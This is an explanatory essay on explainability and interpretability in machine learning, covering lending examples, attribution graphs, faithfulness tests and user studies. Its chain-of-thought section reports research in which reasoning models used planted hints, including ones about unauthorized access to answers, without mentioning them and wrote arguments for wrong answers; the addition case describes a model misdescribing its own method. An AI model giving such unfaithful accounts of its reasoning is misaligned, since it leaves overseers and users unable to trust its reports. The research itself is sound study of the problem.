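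In the last case, researchers have named every feature in a lender's network but don't know how the network combines them. For one applicant, the features for high debt and for a short credit history are both active. If the network only adds up their effects, her risk is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, which is within the lender's limit of 40, and she gets the loan. If it also adds 30 points when both are present, her risk is 70 and the lender refuses her. The names are the same either way, so they cannot explain the decision. The network is partly interpretable and not explainable, at least not by means of the names. (An analyst could still test altered copies of the application, but she could have done that without them.)

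In this last case, the researchers don't know how the features combine, which is a fact about the internals. Once they know it, they can trace any applicant's file to the result. A simple description of both the parts and their connections therefore makes a system explainable. A system can also be explainable without one, since an applicant can follow her path through a decision tree that nobody can describe.

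### A false account of a correct sum

The same separation appears in a commercial language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign of this method among the features that produced the answer.

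They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the result, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), tested this by suppressing some of the features. When the features for a final 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, but the same logic would predict 92, so the description of the two paths is slightly too simple.

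The model's reply describes a valid way to reach 95, but not the way the model used. In the terms of ISO/IEC's draft, it is a justification and not a rationale. A user who accepted it would wrongly believe that she knew how the model reached its answer, and checking the sum would not reveal the mistake, because both methods give 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Their one-word limit also prevented the model from writing out its working before it answered.

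Here, reading the model's internals made the decision explainable after asking the model had failed. It also showed that the model uses the same addition feature outside explicit sums, which retracing one sum could not have revealed. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ended in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

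### Does explainable imply interpretable?

Gilpin and colleagues hold that "explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true." They don't argue for this step by step, but their definitions supply the steps:

1. An explainable model can summarise the reasons for its behaviour, answer relevant questions and undergo an audit.
2. This requires an account of the model that is complete, meaning accurate enough to anticipate what the model will do, and that people can understand.
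3. An account that people can understand is a simple description of the model's internals in meaningful words.
4. A model with such a description is interpretable, so every explainable model is interpretable.
5. A simple description may be too vague to anticipate anything, so some interpretable models are not explainable.

If "explainable" is defined to include "interpretable", then every explainable system is interpretable by definition. If "explainable" instead means that a user can retrace a decision, that conclusion could be false, because an account the user understands may not describe the system's internals.

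The huge tree is the best counterexample. The applicant understands her path completely, and it predicts what would happen to anyone with the same answers, yet the tree has no simple description. Gilpin and colleagues could reply that the path describes the part of the internals that handled her file. But if reading one path is enough, "interpretable" means little more than "retraceable", and the distinction they wanted to draw disappears. That reply isn't even available for counterfactual explanations, because a lender can establish that an applicant would have got the loan without her high debt while knowing nothing about the model's internals.

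The sum over V1 to V28 is a weaker counterexample because anyone told about V14 would ask what it is, which makes the explanation unsatisfactory by Gilpin's own test. The full record of multiplications doesn't count against the claim, because no user can retrace a decision with it, but it does show that completeness is of little use by itself. The network with named features supports the second half of the claim, that interpretable models need not be explainable, but only if the description omits how the features combine.

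Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, reject Gilpin's definitions and come close to reversing the implication. They treat interpretability as a static property, the degree to which a person can inspect a model and analyse it in terms of its parts. Explainability is dynamic and concerns the reasons a system gives for a particular prediction. Readable models such as decision trees are therefore also explainable. A deep neural network becomes explainable once someone adds a module that produces explanations, even if the network itself remains unreadable. They admit that this conflicts with ordinary usage, in which people can explain only what they understand.

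This fits the hard cases better than Gilpin's version does, but adding a module ensures only that the user gets an explanation, not that the explanation is correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku could produce an explanation of its sum on request, but that explanation did not help the user retrace how the model reached the sum.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. If a second model built to explain a black box were completely faithful to what the black box computes, the two would be equal, and nobody would need the original. So an explanation of a real black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the black box. A readable model avoids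 this problem because it is its own explanation, and Rudin argues that it is usually just as accurate.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for those that imitate the model, such as LIME or any small tree or set of rules that stands in for a network. A counterfactual explanation doesn't imitate the model, and the lender can check it by running the model on the altered file. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the easiest change for an applicant depends on personal circumstances that the lender rarely knows. Rudin's own credit model, which has hundreds of combinations, also gives short, exactly correct reasons without presenting the whole model.

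Imitations can also match a model's outputs while using different variables. ProPublica, an American news organisation, built a linear model of the scores from COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict rearrest. Because the linear model depended on race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Gilpin and colleagues cite this analysis as a finding of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions, not an explanation. COMPAS may still treat groups unequally, but her objection means that a judge should not tell a defendant that his race raised his score.

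The strongest part of Rudin's argument is the evidence on accuracy. The readable alternative to COMPAS has only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct predictions and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS. It is also less prone to data-entry errors. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more entries that COMPAS needs, more than half of forms will contain a mistake.

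Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In FICO's challenge, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, readable models performed as well as black boxes. For New York's electrical grid, the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful variables, because engineers who could interpret early results found problems in the data and fixed them. Rudin also describes an image network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the bird's head or throat, with parts of training pictures. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on, but harder to train.

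Rudin thinks there is a general reason for these results. When data are limited, many different models predict about equally well, and the larger that group is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. She presents this as a theory that still needs confirmation, and much of her evidence comes from her own projects. She wrote in 2018 that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but at that time nobody was using language models for tasks such as assessing a loan application written in prose.

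Two philosophers reject the demand for perfect fidelity. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares methods like LIME to idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their subject on purpose and still help people understand it. For example, a physicist may ignore air resistance when calculating how long a stone takes to fall. On this view, an explanation can improve someone's understanding of a black box even if it uses a different procedure and sometimes gives a different output. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes a similar reply to Rudin, arguing that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

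LIME's account of the invented lender supports this reply only in part. Around the refused applicant, LIME fitted a linear model of roughly −3 + 40*D* + 30*S*, where *D* is high debt and *S* a short history. The model gives the correct decision for all four possible applicants and correctly shows that removing either problem would get her the loan. But it gives an applicant with neither problem a risk of −3%, which is impossible, and it leaves out the extra 30 points that the lender adds when both problems are present. This simplification is harmless to the refused applicant but would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the lender penalises people for having several problems at once.

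A physicist knows that the same simplification would fail for a feather, but an applicant who receives a list of attributions usually doesn't know when it would fail. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to increase trust by offering a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand, and they recommend letting people ask for a more detailed, less simple one. When users can understand those limits, Fleisher's reply successfully answers the claim that an imperfect explanation cannot give understanding.

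It weakens Rudin's practical conclusion less. Physicists idealize because they can't replace nature with something simpler, whereas a bank can often replace its model. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use a readable model where it is about as accurate. So Rudin is right about ordinary credit and bail decisions, even though some explanations of black boxes are true. But Fleisher notes that many developers see a real advantage in deep networks for recognising images or translating text.

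### Attribution graphs

For those networks, researchers want a method that traces an output back through parts they can name. An attribution graph, the tool used in the addition example, is an attempt to do this. It is a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt, with lines showing their effects on one another. A language model's layers contain units that process the text at each position, and a mechanism called attention that moves information between positions. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph as follows.

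1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the units in every layer, using only a few active features at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the units compute instead of rewriting their activations. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt through the original model, and hold the attention fixed at the pattern it had on that run.
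3. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove everything that contributes little. The usual settings cut the number of nodes to about a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.
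6. Label the remaining features and group those that do the same job.

In the fourth step, the contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin" contributes 2. Because attention is fixed, the contributions that reach a feature simply add up to its total input.

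Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital. Together, these activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

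The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested its steps on the original network. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but mostly did not affect the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". For this output, the graph provides both explainability and interpretability, since each step has a name and the steps lead to the answer.

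An attribution graph doesn't describe the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the connections that hold across all prompts were mostly hard to understand. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers simplify it further by hand to make readable diagrams. Labels can also be wrong. The team at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake only because arithmetic allowed them to check the feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100.

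Holding attention fixed can leave the most interesting step out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the model's answer to features marking B as the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

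Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to measure. The published examples come from those successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

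## Whether the account is true of the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was convincing but false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account that she believes gives the model's reasoning. If the account is convincing but unfaithful, she could base the defendant's sentence on a factor the model never used, whereas an account that looked like nonsense would at least put her on her guard.

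### Why human approval is a poor test

People can't tell whether an account is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the account. They can only compare it with what they would have expected the model to do. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that measuring whether users make better decisions doesn't show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would put more trust in the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

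An account that looks wrong is just as hard to judge, because it may correctly report that the model relied on something absurd, or it may misdescribe a model that worked sensibly. Many researchers have still relied on appearances. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method of explanation. One in three offered only individual examples as evidence, and one in five tested the method with users.

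Jacovi and Goldberg think supposedly readable models should meet the same standard. Many researchers treated a language model's attention mechanism as a built-in explanation of what the model relied on, until experiments cast doubt on this. The warning matters little for a list of three rules, since anyone can apply the rules by hand and compare the results with the model's. It matters more for a network with one readable part, because the rest of the network may use that part in ways nobody has checked.

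### What simplicity costs

Gilpin and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easily people can understand an account and how much of the system's behaviour they can predict from it. The invented lender, which refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 40, is a small example.

| Account of the lender's model | What a reader could predict from it |
|---|---|
| "It refuses people with high debt." | The decision for three of the four possible applicants |
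| "It refuses people with both high debt and a short credit history." | All four decisions, but no risks |
| Risk is about 2.5 + 35*D* + 25*S* | All four decisions, and each risk to within 7.5 points |
| Risk is 10 + 20*D* + 10*S* + 30*DS* | Every decision and every risk |

The shortest account is also the only one that gets a decision wrong, since the lender approves applicants with high debt and a long credit history. People might still prefer it. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that people who rate accounts are strongly biased towards simple ones, so researchers who rely on such ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

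Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate a method along the whole curve from the simplest account to the most complete. This is possible with LIME, because an analyst can count the terms in its linear model and measure how closely that model's outputs match the black box's.

### Tests without human judges

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who test faithfulness tend to rely on three assumptions, often without stating them. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. If that were true, an imitation that matched all of a model's outputs would be faithful to its reasoning. The addition example is evidence against this assumption, because the method taught in schools and the two parallel paths inside Claude 3.5 Haiku both give 95. An imitation must at least match the model's outputs, but matching them does not prove that it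 works like the original.

Another assumption is that when a model gives similar cases the same result, it reaches that result in a similar way. Suppose two applicants' files differ only by £1 of income and the model gives both the same risk. If an explanation method attributes that risk to debt in one case and to credit history in the other, the method is probably at fault.

The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It leads to a test called erasure. The analyst deletes the parts that an account ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes, or deletes the lowest-ranked parts and checks whether it stays the same. For the invented lender's refused applicant, deleting either the debt or the short history turns the refusal into an approval. The test would therefore support an account that named only one of them,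 and would not reveal that the two together add 30 points.

Passing such tests for every input is hard, because any account simpler than the model leaves something out, and a long enough search will find an input that exposes the omission. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep declaring methods unfaithful because of one counterexample. They want measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, but leave others to develop them.

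### Randomizing the network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways, neither of which requires a correct map for comparison. The first test replaces a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redraws the map at each stage. The second trains a new network on the same data with the labels shuffled. That network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method highlights the same parts of a CT scan whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

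Maps made from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when the experimenters randomized the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced maps that stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. Maps from its combination with Grad-CAM did not change either. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. Someone who saw the crisp outline of a bird might think the network had recognised its shape, when the method had mostly traced edges in the picture.

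For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether people looked at the map's bright areas or at the signs of its values, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. The bird was still visible in the bright areas after the experimenters randomized several blocks of the network, but the signs became unrelated to those in the original map almost at once.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object, a map may highlight that object whether or not the network has learned anything. The experimenters therefore built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures because it highlighted the deciding object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

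This is a good reason not to reject a method for every purpose after it fails on one set of pictures. But passing isn't very informative, because a method passes if its maps depend on the network's parameters in some way, and such maps could still mislead.

### When accounts of the same decision conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. 22 of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen two accounts of the same loan refusal, one with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other with it counting against. Nearly all thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which variables ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

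Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, among them LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 variables. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For photographs, agreement varied with the size of the parts being ranked. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.90 on patches of pixels, while the correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method was 0.001 on single pixels.

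In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of conflicting accounts and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two accounts can conflict without either being false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, treat absent variables the same way and alter the input the same way. The most commonly reported conflicts, such as those between a plain gradient and SHAP, do not meet this condition, so it would be surprising if the methods agreed. By contrast, if integrated gradients gave a different ranking each time it was run with the same settings, that would be a fault in the method.

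This agrees with the results for the invented lender, where correct calculations gave a short credit history anything from 0 to 40 points. The data scientist whose two methods gave opposite signs for bankruptcy may also have two correct results, but the bank still has to work out what each method measured before it writes to the customer. People can also deliberately build an unfair model so that such methods produce a harmless-looking account of it.

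### A limit on what attributions can tell

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. An applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline for comparison is someone who earns £50,000. The lender might have either of these two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at £50,000 (baseline) | 30 | 30 |
| Risk at £30,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value for income | 20 | 20 |
| Risk at £32,000 | 48 | 52 |

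In model A the risk falls steadily as income rises, while in model B the risk rises until income reaches £35,000 and then falls. The attribution is 20 in both cases, because with one variable it has to equal the difference between 50 and 30. An applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether a raise of £2,000 would help.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods with two properties that many people consider desirable, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the attribution it would get by itself.

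The theorem also needs two assumptions. The variable must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline must include values outside that range. The kind of model must also be flexible enough to include lines with a few bends, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the applicant is subject to

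$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Each is calculated for the model that gives the lowest value. A coin flip scores ½ on both, and the attribution is not guaranteed to do better.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying eligibility for cancer trials who concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival in the trial data. The theorem shows that this does not follow, since a variable can have zero attribution and still change the model's output.

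A guarantee about the worst model may be a poor guide to typical ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

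*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, because nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. It offers its own proof that attributions fail even for very simple functions when input variables are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of variables instead. The criticism seems too harsh, since the counterexamples behind the theorem are also simple, and Model B has only one bend.

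The theorem leaves several things possible. Attributions work for linear models. The gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. Variables that are only present or absent, like the invented lender's *D* and *S*, fall outside the assumptions. And the analyst can always change the variable and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often this would detect that a model is sensitive to one variable:

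$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, δ is how far the variable may move, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and *L* is the output's maximum rate of change. With a δ of 5%, an ε of 1% and an *L* of 1, five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may change together, the same test needs about 20,000 runs. An applicant who wants to know whether a raise would help should therefore ask the bank to rerun the model with the higher income, which takes very little computation.

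### Influences that a chain of thought omits

Researchers don't know the true reason for a language model's answer, so they can't delete it from the chain of thought, but they can plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and co-authors gave language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models tended to choose A on a new question and wrote reasons that did not mention the pattern.

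In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. The experimenters added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint in cases where the model had used it. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. For hints which stated that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19%. Chains that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

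Further training helped only a little. When Anthropic trained Claude on harder mathematics and programming problems, Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the training rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for why the wrong answer was correct.

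Other measurements of the same model gave quite different rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained in long reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) put R1's rate at 74.8%. The paper suggests that this differs from Anthropic's figure because its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the language model judging the answers accepted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement.

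No single figure should therefore be taken as R1's overall faithfulness. All the measurements show that the model often leaves out something that changed its answer, in one case out of four even at the highest rate of faithfulness. They also suggest that training in long reasoning made these omissions less common.

The tests don't show how much this matters for harder tasks. Anthropic notes that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing anything down, and that a model may be unable to hide its reasoning on a task where it has to write the steps out. A bank's model that has to work out a risk of 70 in several steps probably uses the steps it writes, but it could still leave out that the applicant's address influenced how it read her file. A planted hint can also reveal only one kind of fault, because a model that mentions the hint may still give a false account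 of the rest of its reasoning.

### Features that depend on the run

Descriptions of a model's internals can also be unfaithful. The features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet left part of the activations in the layer they came from unexplained, and even a small gap could be serious. Suppose a lender's network represents suspected fraud with a weak activation in one file in a thousand. A sparse autoencoder that ignored this activation would still reconstruct the network's activations almost perfectly on average, but nobody could use its features to trace a refusal to suspected fraud.

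Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not the only way to divide up a network's activations. In the invented layer with two neurons and three concepts, for example, an applicant with high debt and late payments has activations of 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder with the original three directions represents her with two active features, "high debt" and "late payments". An autoencoder with a fourth direction, pointing at those activations, can represent her with one feature, which an analyst might name "debtor in arrears".

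Both versions rebuild the activations exactly, but the usual penalty on active features favours the second because it uses only one feature. The same direction is also exactly opposite to the one for a short credit history, so a third analyst could call it "long credit history", and the activations alone don't determine which name is right.

Separate training runs on the same model can differ in this way. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features may be unstable from run to run while the subspaces they occupy (each the set of all mixtures of a few directions) recur. For example, two runs might produce the same subspace for money troubles but divide it into different features. A claim about the subspace would then be safer than a claim about any single feature.

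### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

People and labelling models usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. Suppose the 20 loan files that most activate a feature all show late payments, so an analyst calls it "late payer". If thousands of files from people who recently moved house also activate it weakly, the name misleads her about most of the files that activate the feature. Something like this probably happened with OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, since far fewer of them scored well on random passages than on passages that included the strongest examples.

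*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the reasoning behind the randomization tests to whole-sentence descriptions of activations. A check on such a description must be able to refute it. Finding the sentence apt is not enough, since a vague sentence will fit almost anything. The analyst has to predict from the description what the model would do if something were different, then change the model's internals and see whether it does. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, the paper treats the result as a matter of degree.

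### What an intervention adds

An analyst who only observes a network can show that it contains certain information, but not that it uses that information. For example, she might train a small model that identifies applicants' home regions from the activations of a lender's network with 90% accuracy, yet the region may have no effect on any decision. If she changes the activations that carry the region and the predicted risk stays the same for every applicant she tries, she has some evidence that the network does not use it. Hu and colleagues note that the same is true of brains. Researchers can read the category of an object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

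If intervening on part of a model changes the output, that part matters, but several mechanisms may fit the result. Suppose an analyst switches off the "high debt" feature for the refused applicant, and the applicant's risk falls from 70 to 20. The lender's real formula predicts this, but so does a rival formula, 20 + 50*D*, which leaves out credit history. To tell the formulas apart, the analyst needs an experiment for which their predictions differ. Switching off "short history" instead would lower the risk to 30 under the real formula but leave it at 70 under the rival.

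Interventions can also mislead by showing no effect. If a network carries information about debt in two places and either is sufficient, switching off one changes nothing, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that that place plays no part. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers switch off some of a language model's attention components, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

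The opposite mistake is to credit a part with a function it doesn't have. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region, the song eventually recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits that the bird needs for singing. Switching off a feature in a network may similarly give later layers a combination of activations they never received in training. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value for another input, is less disruptive, but the results can depend on how the researcher alters the input and measures success.

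One remedy is to combine interventions. When experimenters silenced a planning area in one half of the brain in mice preparing a movement, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before it was time to move. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown by itself.

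Hu and colleagues, who offer principles but no new experiments, ask researchers to state what operation a part of a model performs and to predict, before intervening, what should and should not change. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas came close to this, because the two-step account implied which features should weaken and which should not. In the addition example, one suppression gave an answer one lower than the account implied, so the account of the two paths is broadly faithful but wrong in at least one detail.

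## What users understand and what the law entitles them to know

A faithful explanation of a model can still be useless to the person who receives it. Explainability and interpretability depend on the person as well as the model, so examining the model alone cannot establish either.

Researchers test explanations by measuring what people can do with them. They check whether people can predict the model's output for a new case, whether they notice when the model is wrong, and whether they make better decisions with the explanation than without it. The last measure matters most to a bank. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), some studies instead ask participants how well they understand the system or how much they trust it. Those answers are weaker evidence, because people can feel sure of a false explanation.

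### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that researchers can't vary or measure interpretability directly. They can only vary things that might affect it, such as the number of input variables, and observe what people do. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used two input variables for some participants and eight for others. Some saw its parameters, and others saw only its predictions.

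Participants who saw the parameters of the two-variable model were best at predicting its output, as one would expect, since they could calculate it themselves. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and participants who saw the parameters were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. In one test case, the model overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors suspect that information overload was the cause, because the extra numbers drew attention away from the flat's unusual combination of rooms.

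A bank can't assume that a loan officer who can calculate a score by hand will notice when the score is wrong. If a clerk has typed 20 late payments instead of 2, an officer who is busy multiplying that number by 12 may get the arithmetic right and miss the typing error.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and co-authors studied which kinds of complexity make an explanation harder to use. Participants read rules about which food or medicine suited an invented alien, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict the rules' output, check whether a given output followed from the rules, or say whether a change in the input would change the output. The experimenters varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. Complexity reduced speed much more than accuracy. New concepts slowed people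 down most, while repeated terms made little difference.

These results suggest that an explanation's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to read. A lender could shorten its rules by defining a "strained borrower" as someone with high debt and recent late payments, and using that term throughout. This would help an analyst who works with the rules every day, but an applicant who reads them once might read the longer version faster.

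Explanations that take a long time to read may not help people catch errors, because people may hardly read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study in which many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

### Deciding better

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations help people and an AI system achieve more together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team, so people would have done best by accepting the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from an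 American law school admission test.

The AI's recommendations improved the participants' results, but explaining the recommendations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and the harm from accepting more wrong recommendations can cancel out the benefit of accepting more right ones.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
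|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 + 8 = 80 |

The officer makes the same number of mistakes as before, but the mix is different. She overrules the AI less often when it is right, and she also corrects fewer of its errors. If the bank employs her mainly to catch errors, the explanations have made her worse at her job.

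Other results are less discouraging. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts are positive or negative. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. People are generally poor at detecting deception, so accepting more of the AI's advice was probably a good policy. The reanalysis also estimates how much participants could have gained by using the explanations as well as possible. Most of the potential gain would have come from helping people use information in the text itself, which could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other compared with seeing only the AI's prediction.

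The kind of explanation may matter too. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* compared several kinds in a loan-application task. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy and explanations based on input variables did not, although participants found the counterfactual ones harder to understand.

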